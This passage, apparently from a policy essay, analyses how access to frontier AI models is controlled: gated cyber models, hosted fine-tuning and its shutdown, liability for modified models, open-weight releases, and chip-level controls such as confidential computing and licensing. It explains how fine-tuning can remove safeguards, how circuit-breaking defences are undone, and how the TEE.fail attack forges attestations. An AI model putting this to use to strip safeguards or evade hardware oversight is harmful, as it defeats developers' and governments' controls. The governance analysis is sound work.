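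The companies reply that they can't give unknown defenders the same help without also giving it to unknown attackers, and that early access lets defenders repair software before attackers have equally good tools. The results partly support this. 정 reports that Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, about 33,000 of them high-risk. Riley reports that Mozilla has already fixed many of the 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped find in its Firefox browser. But these results came from organizations the companies had admitted, and nobody can know how many flaws rejected applicants would have found.

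The companies have answered the complaint partly by widening access. OpenAI trained its later cyber models to refuse less, and Anthropic's new levels are open to universities as well as large companies. Access is still most limited for independent researchers, who can't apply for Red however good their record, while a company can apply on behalf of a junior employee. OpenAI prefers organizations, presumably because they have administrators, managed logins and a business to lose. It says it is working to give approved Blue users fewer refusals on Astra, which would help individuals who don't work for an organization.

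## Who may fine-tune a frontier model

Permission to use a hosted model doesn't include permission to change it. A firewall company with Red access can use GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack its own code, but it can't fine-tune the model on its engineers' past findings. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all from April 2025, as models customers can train on their own examples.

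Customers mostly fine-tune to make a model do one narrow job more reliably. Suppose a hospital wants discharge summaries in its house style, each with the right billing codes. It could put its rules and a few examples in every request, but it would pay for the model to read them every time. After fine-tuning, it could leave most of them out. But according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a tuned version of a recent Gemini model costs 1.5 times as much to use as the original, so the hospital saves money only if shorter requests would otherwise cut its bill by more than a third.

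### How a hosted service works

The hospital never handles the model's weights. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. The hospital prepares a file of examples, each containing a request and the answer it wants. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 and suggests starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.
2. It uploads the file and chooses a base model. The provider may screen the examples and reject the job.
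3. The provider trains the model on its own machines, which can take minutes or hours. Google trains an adapter and leaves the original weights alone.
4. The provider may test the result and refuse to put it into service.
5. The hospital receives a name or network address for the tuned model and sends requests to it, much as it did to the original.

The provider keeps the adapter as well as the base model. Google lets customers encrypt a tuned model with a key they manage, but that doesn't let them run the model anywhere else.

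In reinforcement learning, the hospital supplies requests and a grader instead of model answers. Google's service scores each of the model's attempts between −1 and 1. The grader can compare an answer with a known correct one, run the customer's own code, or ask another Gemini model for a judgment. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 such graders with different weights. If the hospital gives the billing code a weight of 0.7 and the layout 0.3, an answer with the right code and the wrong layout scores:

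0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An answer with the wrong code in a perfect layout scores −0.4, so training pushes the model toward correct codes first. This method needs only dozens to a few hundred requests, but the hospital must specify precisely what it wants to reward.

### What the provider can check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automated checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4 on its Azure cloud. The first rates the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. The second holds simulated conversations with the trained model. If the model gives harmful answers too often, Microsoft won't deploy it. Customers can't change the limits. When a training run fails either check, Microsoft doesn't charge for it and tells the customer which categories caused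 the failure.

Like Apple's notarization of Mac programs, these checks need no human reviewer and don't take the product's purpose into account. They might reject a psychiatric ward's notes because the notes describe self-harm. They could also accept a file of politely worded but false medical advice, since false advice isn't one of the four categories.

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a developer has trained into a model. Screening examples one by one may not prevent this, because the effect depends on what the model learns from all of them together. Even honest customers can weaken safeguards by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which training on common, harmless data made models less safe. With reinforcement learning, there are no sample answers to screen, so the provider would have to work out what the customer's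 grader rewards.

Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems because it measures behavior, though only on the questions the testers think to ask. A host can also keep screening requests and answers after deployment, with a separate system that the customer's training doesn't change. This is a good reason to prefer hosted fine-tuning to handing over the weights.

### OpenAI closes its service

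OpenAI used to encourage fine-tuning. It opened GPT-4o to customers' training in August 2024, in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). The following year it told businesses that a standard GPT model was like "a store-bought suit" and that fine-tuning was "the tailored option", as Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, recalls. It then began closing the self-serve service in stages, which OpenAI dates as follows:

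- **May 7, 2026.** Organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- **July 2, 2026.** Organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the option too.
- **January 6, 2027.** The remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. It will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, so a customer who starts a final fine-tuning job on January 5 will get about nine days' use from the resulting model. GPT-4.1 nano isn't on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Some customers may be able to keep an old model running by buying dedicated capacity.

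In May, customers knew only that their tuned models would last as long as the base models. OpenAI announced the January date on October 14, three months ahead. Its published minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI doesn't explain there why GPT-4.1 got three months.

OpenAI's stated reasons for ending fine-tuning were about usefulness and cost. In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

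Others in the industry largely agreed. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, observed that a few specialists, including Cursor, were training models more than ever, while everyone else had turned to improving the prompts and tools around a model. Cursor's maker could train models because it built on open weights. In the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer guessed that OpenAI might be saving money and complained that the decision hurt the main appeal of its services.

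Some customers still wanted fine-tuning. Microsoft reported that hundreds of its customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Hundreds is a small number for a service that more than 18,000 organizations were using by late 2023, which fits OpenAI's account. But those customers evidently relied heavily on fine-tuning.

Microsoft also offered the closest alternative by extending training on those two models for its existing customers. New customers had until March 31, 2026, so a company that first heard of OpenAI's plans in May was too late. OpenAI suggests moving to a newer model and prompting it, and recommends GPT-6 Luna for users of GPT-4.1.

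### Apple's adapters

Apple ran a fine-tuning program that was much closer to phone-style gatekeeping. It let developers train as they liked but controlled what they could deploy.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for fine-tuning the language model built into iPhones, iPads and Macs. Any member of Apple's paid developer program could download it, along with a copy of the model, after accepting the terms. Training ran on the developer's machine, either a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux computer with graphics chips. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. The examples could stay on that machine, so Apple didn't need to see them.

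A developer could also test the adapter locally without asking Apple. To deploy it in an app, the holder of the developer account had to request an entitlement. Apple told developers to check their adapters for quality and safety themselves.

OpenAI could decide who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 because it kept the weights on its servers. Apple gave developers a working copy of its model and relied on control of execution, since its devices run an app only with the permissions Apple has signed. A developer's Linux computer has no such check, so Apple had only the toolkit's terms to stop someone from using the model there for something else. Apple's model is also small enough to run on a phone, so Apple had much less to lose from sharing copies than the developer of a frontier model would.

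Each adapter worked with only one version of Apple's model, because training fits an adapter to a particular set of weights. For each new version, developers had to download a new toolkit and train again, while keeping the old adapters available for people who hadn't updated. Adapters were about 160 megabytes each, too big to include several in one app, so Apple had developers put them on a server from which each phone could download the right one.

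Apple then stopped updating the toolkit. The last release, version 26.0.0, doesn't work with version 27 or later of its operating systems. An app that depends on an adapter can keep using it on older systems but needs something else for users who update. Apple gave no reason and named no replacement in the toolkit's notice.

Apple already advised developers to try better prompts or connect the model to outside sources of information before fine-tuning. Its larger server model is free for small developers, but it won't help a developer who needs to change the model itself. That developer could fine-tune a small open-weight model and run it inside the app, which Apple's rules have allowed other apps to do. The app would then have to include or download a whole model instead of sharing the one already on the phone.

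Each customization depended on a base model that the customer didn't control, and would stop working when that model was gone. Apple therefore didn't have to revoke any entitlements to end the program, and OpenAI didn't have to delete any tuned models.

### What a hospital could tune now

Of the three leading American developers, Google still offers the most options for fine-tuning. Its cloud customers can train models with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning. The models available include Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026 and will keep until at least May 19, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Reinforcement learning is limited to that model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which belongs to the newer Gemini 4 family. Google's earlier offer was broader. A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute,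 a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found that customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic offered only smaller or older models for tuning.

Anthropic offered fine-tuning through Amazon. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, as tunable in one Amazon region. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Haiku entered its retirement period on Bedrock on March 10, after which Amazon accepts no new training jobs, and that it shut down on September 10. Sawers was therefore already out of date in May when he named Claude on Bedrock as an alternative to OpenAI. Customers now appear to have no Claude model left to tune.

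Amazon announced on December 2, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), that customers could run Claude models in their own data centers on Amazon's systems. A hospital might want this to keep patient records on site. Where the machines are doesn't determine who may change the model, just as owning an iPhone doesn't let someone change its operating system.

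Open-weight models give the hospital the most choice, even if it wants someone else to run the training. Amazon Bedrock offers reinforcement learning for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen models (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026)). Amazon's SageMaker, which already supported Llama and DeepSeek models, added Google's Gemma 4 in June (AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026)). Google also trains Gemma 4 for customers (Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

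The table shows the choices of a hospital that has never fine-tuned a model and has no existing contracts of this kind.

| Model | Where | Could it start in December 2026? | Who would hold the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No; active customers have until January 6 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft | No; Microsoft extended training only for existing customers | Microsoft |
| Claude | Amazon Bedrock | No; the one tunable model has shut down | Nobody |
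| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud | Yes | Google, which gives the hospital an address for it |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Amazon |
| Apple's on-device model | The hospital's own computer | Yes, for version 26 systems; deployment needs an entitlement | The hospital holds the adapter |
| Gemma 4 | Amazon SageMaker or Google Cloud | Yes | The cloud service, at least at first; the base weights are public |
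| Gemma 4 | The hospital's own computers | Yes | The hospital |

In the two Gemma rows, unlike the others, the customer can go elsewhere if a provider stops offering fine-tuning. When Bedrock stopped accepting new training jobs for Meta's Llama 3.3 on September 30, a customer could take the same training examples to Microsoft, whose own service includes Llama 3.3, or download the model. Neither option was available for Claude 3 Haiku. If the hospital wants a summary writer that lasts ten years, having these options may matter more than a somewhat better model.

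For the most part, only the developers' own staff can fine-tune the strongest models. An outside company can start using GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 within hours, but neither developer offers a public service for fine-tuning its model.

### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Gemini on its old records, and the new version starts leaving drug allergies out of its summaries. Google knows how it trained the original model, but it doesn't know what a good summary looks like at this hospital. The hospital knows its patients and what their summaries should include, but not what else its examples may have changed in the model. Williams and colleagues would call Google the upstream developer and the hospital a downstream developer, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built.

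One of the three government responses compared is to regulate downstream developers directly, which would let the government act against the company that made the dangerous change. But there are thousands of these developers, many of them small, and rules written for large AI companies could drive them out of business or go unenforced.

Regulation could instead make upstream developers responsible for foreseeable changes to their models. They would have to check who their customers are, restrict risky kinds of training, and account for later modification when assessing a model's dangers. There are far fewer upstream developers than downstream ones, and several already do some of this. But a developer facing penalties for its customers' changes has an incentive to ban changes altogether or keep customers under close surveillance. A company could also evade rules that bind only upstream developers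 by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

The remaining option is to pass no new rules, publish voluntary guidance, and let the courts assign blame under existing negligence law. This burdens only those who cause harm. But an injured patient would have to prove what went wrong inside a model that neither company fully understands, and a contract between the two companies may already have shifted the cost to the hospital.

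Williams and colleagues favor guidance now and duties on upstream developers, with rules for some downstream developers later if enough harm appears. They found few confirmed cases of harm from modified models so far, partly because it's hard to trace harm to a modification. The later rules would cover developers who change an already regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reason to think the result is unacceptably risky. These developers would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken measures to reduce it.

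This seems sensible for hosted models, where the provider can screen training, test the result and withdraw it. It works less well for downloaded weights, as Williams and colleagues accept, because the upstream developer can do few of these things. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime won't register. The rule would mainly give a regulator grounds to act against an identifiable company.

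Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. Developers often keep the original training figure secret, so if the company can't find out or estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For the most capable class of models, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

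To see how high this line is, take a model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Tuning the whole model on a billion tokens therefore takes:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the tuning adds 0.06 percent. The company would need about 556 billion tokens to reach one third of the original computation. If the hospital trained three times on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it would process 6 million tokens and use less than 0.0004 percent of the original computation.

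The threshold intentionally exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected the rules to cover very few downstream developers. But computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. They cite research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Removing safeguards can also take little computation, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous and stay hundreds of times below the threshold.

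Staying below the computation threshold means only that the hospital isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model. It still has its ordinary duties to patients, and a doctor who signs a summary that omits the patient's allergy can't use the threshold to shift the blame to Google.

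## Downloaded weights and chips that could refuse to run them

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, on the website Hugging Face. Anyone can deploy the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command that installs free software for running models and another that downloads the weights and starts a server. Neither command requires a Moonshot account or a stated purpose.

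A downloaded copy of the model is much like a copy of a PC program. Moonshot can release a better version or take down the page, but it can't recall the copies people already have. It also can't see what people ask those copies to do, so it can't tell a student from someone writing malware. Anyone with a copy can retrain it until it stops refusing, then post the altered version for others to download.

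The main obstacle for the new owner is the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A high-end Nvidia chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least ten chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. Few hobbyists can buy that hardware, but a company can rent it. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost $80 an hour. The cloud provider could refuse, but it usually doesn't know which model a customer is running.

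### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

If open-weight models were years behind closed ones, a gate on hosted models would cover nearly everything dangerous. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for each major open-weight release by counting the days between when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and when the open model's weights became public.

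| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Kimi was 93 days behind by then, because an open-weight model's lag grows every day until someone releases a better one. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

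Other measurements mostly put the gap at around four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

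The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, scoring 65.7 percent to Claude's 66.4 percent. On a test that requires rebuilding entire programs, it scores 31.5 percent, while the best commercial model scores 65.0 percent, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

Hosted models' access controls are strictest for hacking. In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent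 for leading US models. In May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at writing exploits, so that lead may be shrinking.

A gate on hosted models therefore delays access to their capabilities. Sixty-four days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, anyone it had refused could download a model with the same overall score and use it without any checks. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before open-weight models can exploit them, and members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing have used it to search for flaws. But repairs take time to reach users. According to a report from October, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight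 model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them.

Failures of the gate can shorten the delay. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleged in February, then part of what the gate was meant to protect leaked through ordinary accounts.

No single government can cut off the supply of open weights either. Open models come from China, the United States and also France, where Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models this summer and decided against it. A ban would not have removed existing copies.

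### Why a leak is worse than a bad app

Some developers want to let customers hold a protected copy of a hosted model. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 100 licensees, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them while it holds the license. Each licensee then has a 0.99 chance of keeping the weights safe. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so:

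chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each licensee's chance is 0.1 percent instead, the total falls to about 10 percent. To keep the total below 5 percent, each licensee's chance would have to be below about 0.05 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has enough experience with such licensees to estimate the real ones.

Licensees also differ in how well they protect the weights, and a thief can target the weakest. If 99 licensees each have a 0.1 percent chance of a leak and one careless licensee has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10 percent to about 28 percent. A developer would reduce the risk more by finding and refusing that one applicant than by halving the chance of a leak at each of the other 99.

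A 1 percent failure rate would be good for an app store. If one developer in 100 is a fraud, the harm is limited to people who install that developer's app before the store removes it. But one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everyone in the world, including people the model's developer refused, and the developer can't remove it.

In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta got some copies taken down, but the model stayed available. A Mistral model that later leaked from one of the company's customers also stayed available.

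A leak does more damage the further hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. If an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared in three months anyway, the leak mainly brings that date forward.

### License terms

A license is the weakest protection for downloaded weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license, and many open-weight models have terms that forbid certain uses or require large companies to pay or give credit. A business with customers and lawyers will probably comply, because it has something to lose and its rivals may report it.

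A license does little to restrain people the developer can't sue. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the army, had used Llama to build a military chatbot. Meta called the use unauthorized, but it couldn't cut off access to weights the researchers had already downloaded, and a Chinese court was unlikely to rule against the army.

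### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to release a model that never learned dangerous skills. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and K3 solved 33.3 percent. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot scored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, at 85.7 percent, so someone who wanted more of this ability than the released version has could download that model instead.

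Two things probably explain the small effect. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, after the model had already been trained on all of K3's data. Second, hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was working hard to improve.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough version of the idea on a different subject. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted some of the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they tested for that knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology.

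The filter had two stages. A list of keywords cleared about 92 percent of the documents with almost no computation. A small language model then classified the rest, since an article that mentions pathogens may be harmless. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught, about 8 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training and didn't harm the models' unrelated abilities.

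O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later safety training could withstand.

This is the best evidence that an open-weight model can carry a lasting safeguard, but the attack was still small. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the original training text. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the attack took:

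6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One high-end chip can do that in less than a day. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text is probably harder. A frontier model would take far more computation to retrain, but it might learn from fewer examples.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker with the right papers could get around much of their ignorance. Another safeguard, applied after training, helped against this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

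Filtering seems most promising when the danger comes from rare facts that few other tasks require, such as details of particular viruses. It will probably work less well for hacking, because a capable programmer can often work out the missing step.

### Weights that resist retraining

Developers can also try to make the safeguards hard to remove. In one method, called circuit breaking, a developer trains adapters that scramble the model's internal calculations on harmful subjects and leave its calculations on other subjects unchanged. In another, the developer attacks these internal calculations during training so that the model learns to stay safe under attack.

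According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier research showed that attackers could consistently undo such methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. One explanation they quote is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what the model can do, so the ability remains underneath and a little more training brings it back.

Even with a much stronger method, the developer must choose its defense before release, while attackers can try new attacks on the same weights for years. Nintendo had this problem with the flaw in the early Switch's chip. It could at least sell a corrected console, whereas old copies of an open-weight model still work as well as ever.

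### Encrypted weights for approved chips

Changing the weights can't give the developer lasting control if the owner's machine will run any version of them. The alternative is to have the chip do some of the checking. It could do several kinds of checks, for different purposes.

| Control | What it decides | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop someone from running Kimi K3.1 Pro? |
|---|---|---|---|
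| Encrypted weights for attested chips | Who can read one protected model's weights | On sale | No |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is where it should be | Voluntary software; a bill in Congress | No |
| Time-limited licenses | Whether a chip works at all | Proposed | Only by stopping the chip |
| Limits on linking chips | How large a cluster someone can build | Proposed | No, because a small cluster is enough |
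| Chips that run only signed models | Which models run | An idea that needs new chips | Yes, on those chips |

Confidential computing is already on sale. It is a mode in which a chip protects data even from the person who owns the machine. Nvidia has offered it on its main data-center chips since the H100 generation. It relies on attestation, as OpenAI's login devices do, but here the hardware also reports what software it is running. A developer could use it to put a model in a customer's building as follows:

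1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, which is useless by itself.
2. The customer's server starts up and asks for the key. The developer's computer replies with a random number.
3. The server and its AI chips return signed reports containing that number and a fingerprint of the software they are running. The number shows that the reports are new and not recordings.
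4. The developer checks the signatures against the chip makers' public keys, and the fingerprints against a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key over an encrypted connection to the protected part of the machine, which decrypts the weights there.

The customer can now use the model but can't read or copy its weights. The developer can require the server to request the key again every day, and can refuse it to a customer who has broken the terms. This gives the developer back some of the control it would have over a hosted model, including the power to withdraw the model.

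In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI asked the industry to build much of this to protect weights from theft. It wanted each chip to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips belonging to approved parties. A chip with these features still runs any unencrypted model its owner loads, so the same server could run Claude from encrypted weights and also run Kimi without restriction.

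### Frontier models on customers' premises

Banks, hospitals and governments often can't send their data to someone else's servers, so there is a market for locked models. Google has offered Gemini on customers' premises since 2025 as part of Google Distributed Cloud, using Nvidia chips with confidential computing. One version works without an internet connection. Amazon plans to run Claude, another frontier model, in customers' own data centers.

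These arrangements bring back the problem of the game console, because a customer can open the server's case, whereas a host controls who enters its data center. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's main processor and its memory, and used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. On AMD processors, they extracted keys from software running in the protected part of the machine. The Intel keys let them forge the kind of report that a developer would check in step 4, and they showed that this also undermined the protection of AI work on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

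With a forged report, a thief could get the developer to send the key to a machine that doesn't protect it. The developer can add tamper-resistant cases, cameras and inspections, and can choose customers carefully. But the leak calculation still applies to every site, and even if most hospitals have no wish to steal a model, one bribed technician may be enough to leak it. A developer would be wise to start with a few customers, and perhaps with a model whose theft it could tolerate.

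Running offline also makes it harder to withdraw access. If a server never connects to the developer, the developer can't withhold the next day's key and has to rely on an expiry date built into the software and a clock that the customer can't turn back.

### Licenses for chips and limits on linking them

Other proposals would control the chips themselves. Most began as ways to enforce US export rules, after the government found that chips banned from sale to China were still reaching it through other countries.

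*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, describes two designs. In one, offline licensing, a chip works only with a signed license issued for that chip and valid for a limited amount of use. The chip tracks its use and stops working when the license runs out. The owner then has to request another, and the issuer can refuse if the chip is missing from the data center where it belongs. Because the license is a small file, someone can carry it to a machine with no internet connection.

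*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes similar licenses. It cites the iPhone as evidence that chips can enforce rules against their owners' wishes, and notes that AI chips already contain many of the necessary parts. Nvidia's chips, for instance, check that Nvidia has signed their built-in software. The comparison is fair but limited, because the iPhone checks each app, whereas a chip license would cover whatever its holder runs. The issuer would have to learn about misuse in some other way before it could refuse to renew a license.

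RAND's other design, the "fixed set", lets each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Its links to chips outside the group are slow. This is meant to stop someone from collecting many small batches of chips and joining them into a cluster for training a frontier model.

Limiting the bandwidth between chips would slow training because the chips must constantly share their updates. If they had to exchange two bytes for each of a trillion weights, they would transfer two terabytes at every step. This would take about 33 minutes over a link limited to one gigabyte per second. A run of 50,000 steps would then spend more than three years on communication.

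Some training methods can get around part of this limit. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, separate groups of chips share updates 500 times less often. In the example above, that would cut three years to a little over two days. The method has drawbacks, and the researchers tested it on small models, but a rule based on today's training methods may become outdated while the chips are still in use.

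Scale is the more serious limitation when the aim is to control who may fine-tune or deploy a model. Sixteen chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a modest cluster can train an adapter for it. A limit on how many chips can work together would have to permit groups of that size to allow normal business use.

### Chips that run only signed models

A chip that ran only signed models would be the closest equivalent of the iPhone's gatekeeping. It would hold a public key, compute a fingerprint of any weights its owner loaded, and block any without a valid signature. A leaked or open-weight model would not run on that chip until the gatekeeper signed it.

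AI models run by multiplying tables of numbers, but so do weather forecasts, medical scanners and video games, so a chip has no built-in way to distinguish them. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining only had to recognize one well-known calculation, and it still failed. To check every model, a chip would have to either recognize AI reliably or require approval for every program, as on a phone.

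A chip that ran only approved programs could still run unapproved weights. If the gatekeeper signed a general program for multiplying matrices, the chip's owner could use it with any weights, much as some apps approved by Apple let iPhone users run open-weight models. To prevent this, the gatekeeper would have to forbid general tools that researchers and engineers use every day.

A list of banned models would be easier to manage but much easier to evade. Changing one weight out of 2.8 trillion changes the model's fingerprint but has no noticeable effect on its answers. An owner can also reorder the rows and columns of the model's tables consistently without changing any answers. The chip would have to recognize a banned model by what its weights compute, and nobody has an efficient and reliable way to do that.

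Fine-tuning adds another difficulty because every training step produces new, unsigned weights. The chip would have to either block training, which would ruin it as an AI chip, or allow it without being able to check what the weights have become. Perhaps it could allow training and require a signature only before deployment, but it would then have to distinguish deployment from tests of a half-finished model.

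Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A secure processor beside the AI chip would monitor the chip's instructions and data and block work that broke the current rules. A sealed enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open it. The rules could change after the chip was sold, but any change might need the agreement of several parties, such as rival governments. This addresses one fear about gatekeepers, that a single company or country could rewrite the rules.

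With such a design, a chip could in principle require proof that a model had passed its safety tests, though no company sells one that does. The chip would still need a way to identify which computations count as running that model, and its enclosure would have to resist tampering by owners with laboratories and years to work on it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, has a more modest aim. It would require checks on where advanced AI chips are, in order to catch smuggling to China. As drafted, it allows facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

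The signal method relies on the speed of light, which covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond. A trusted computer sends the chip a new number, the chip signs and returns it, and the computer times the trip:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometers of that computer, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer. To hide a chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract its signing key or disconnect it, in which case its failure to respond would raise suspicion.

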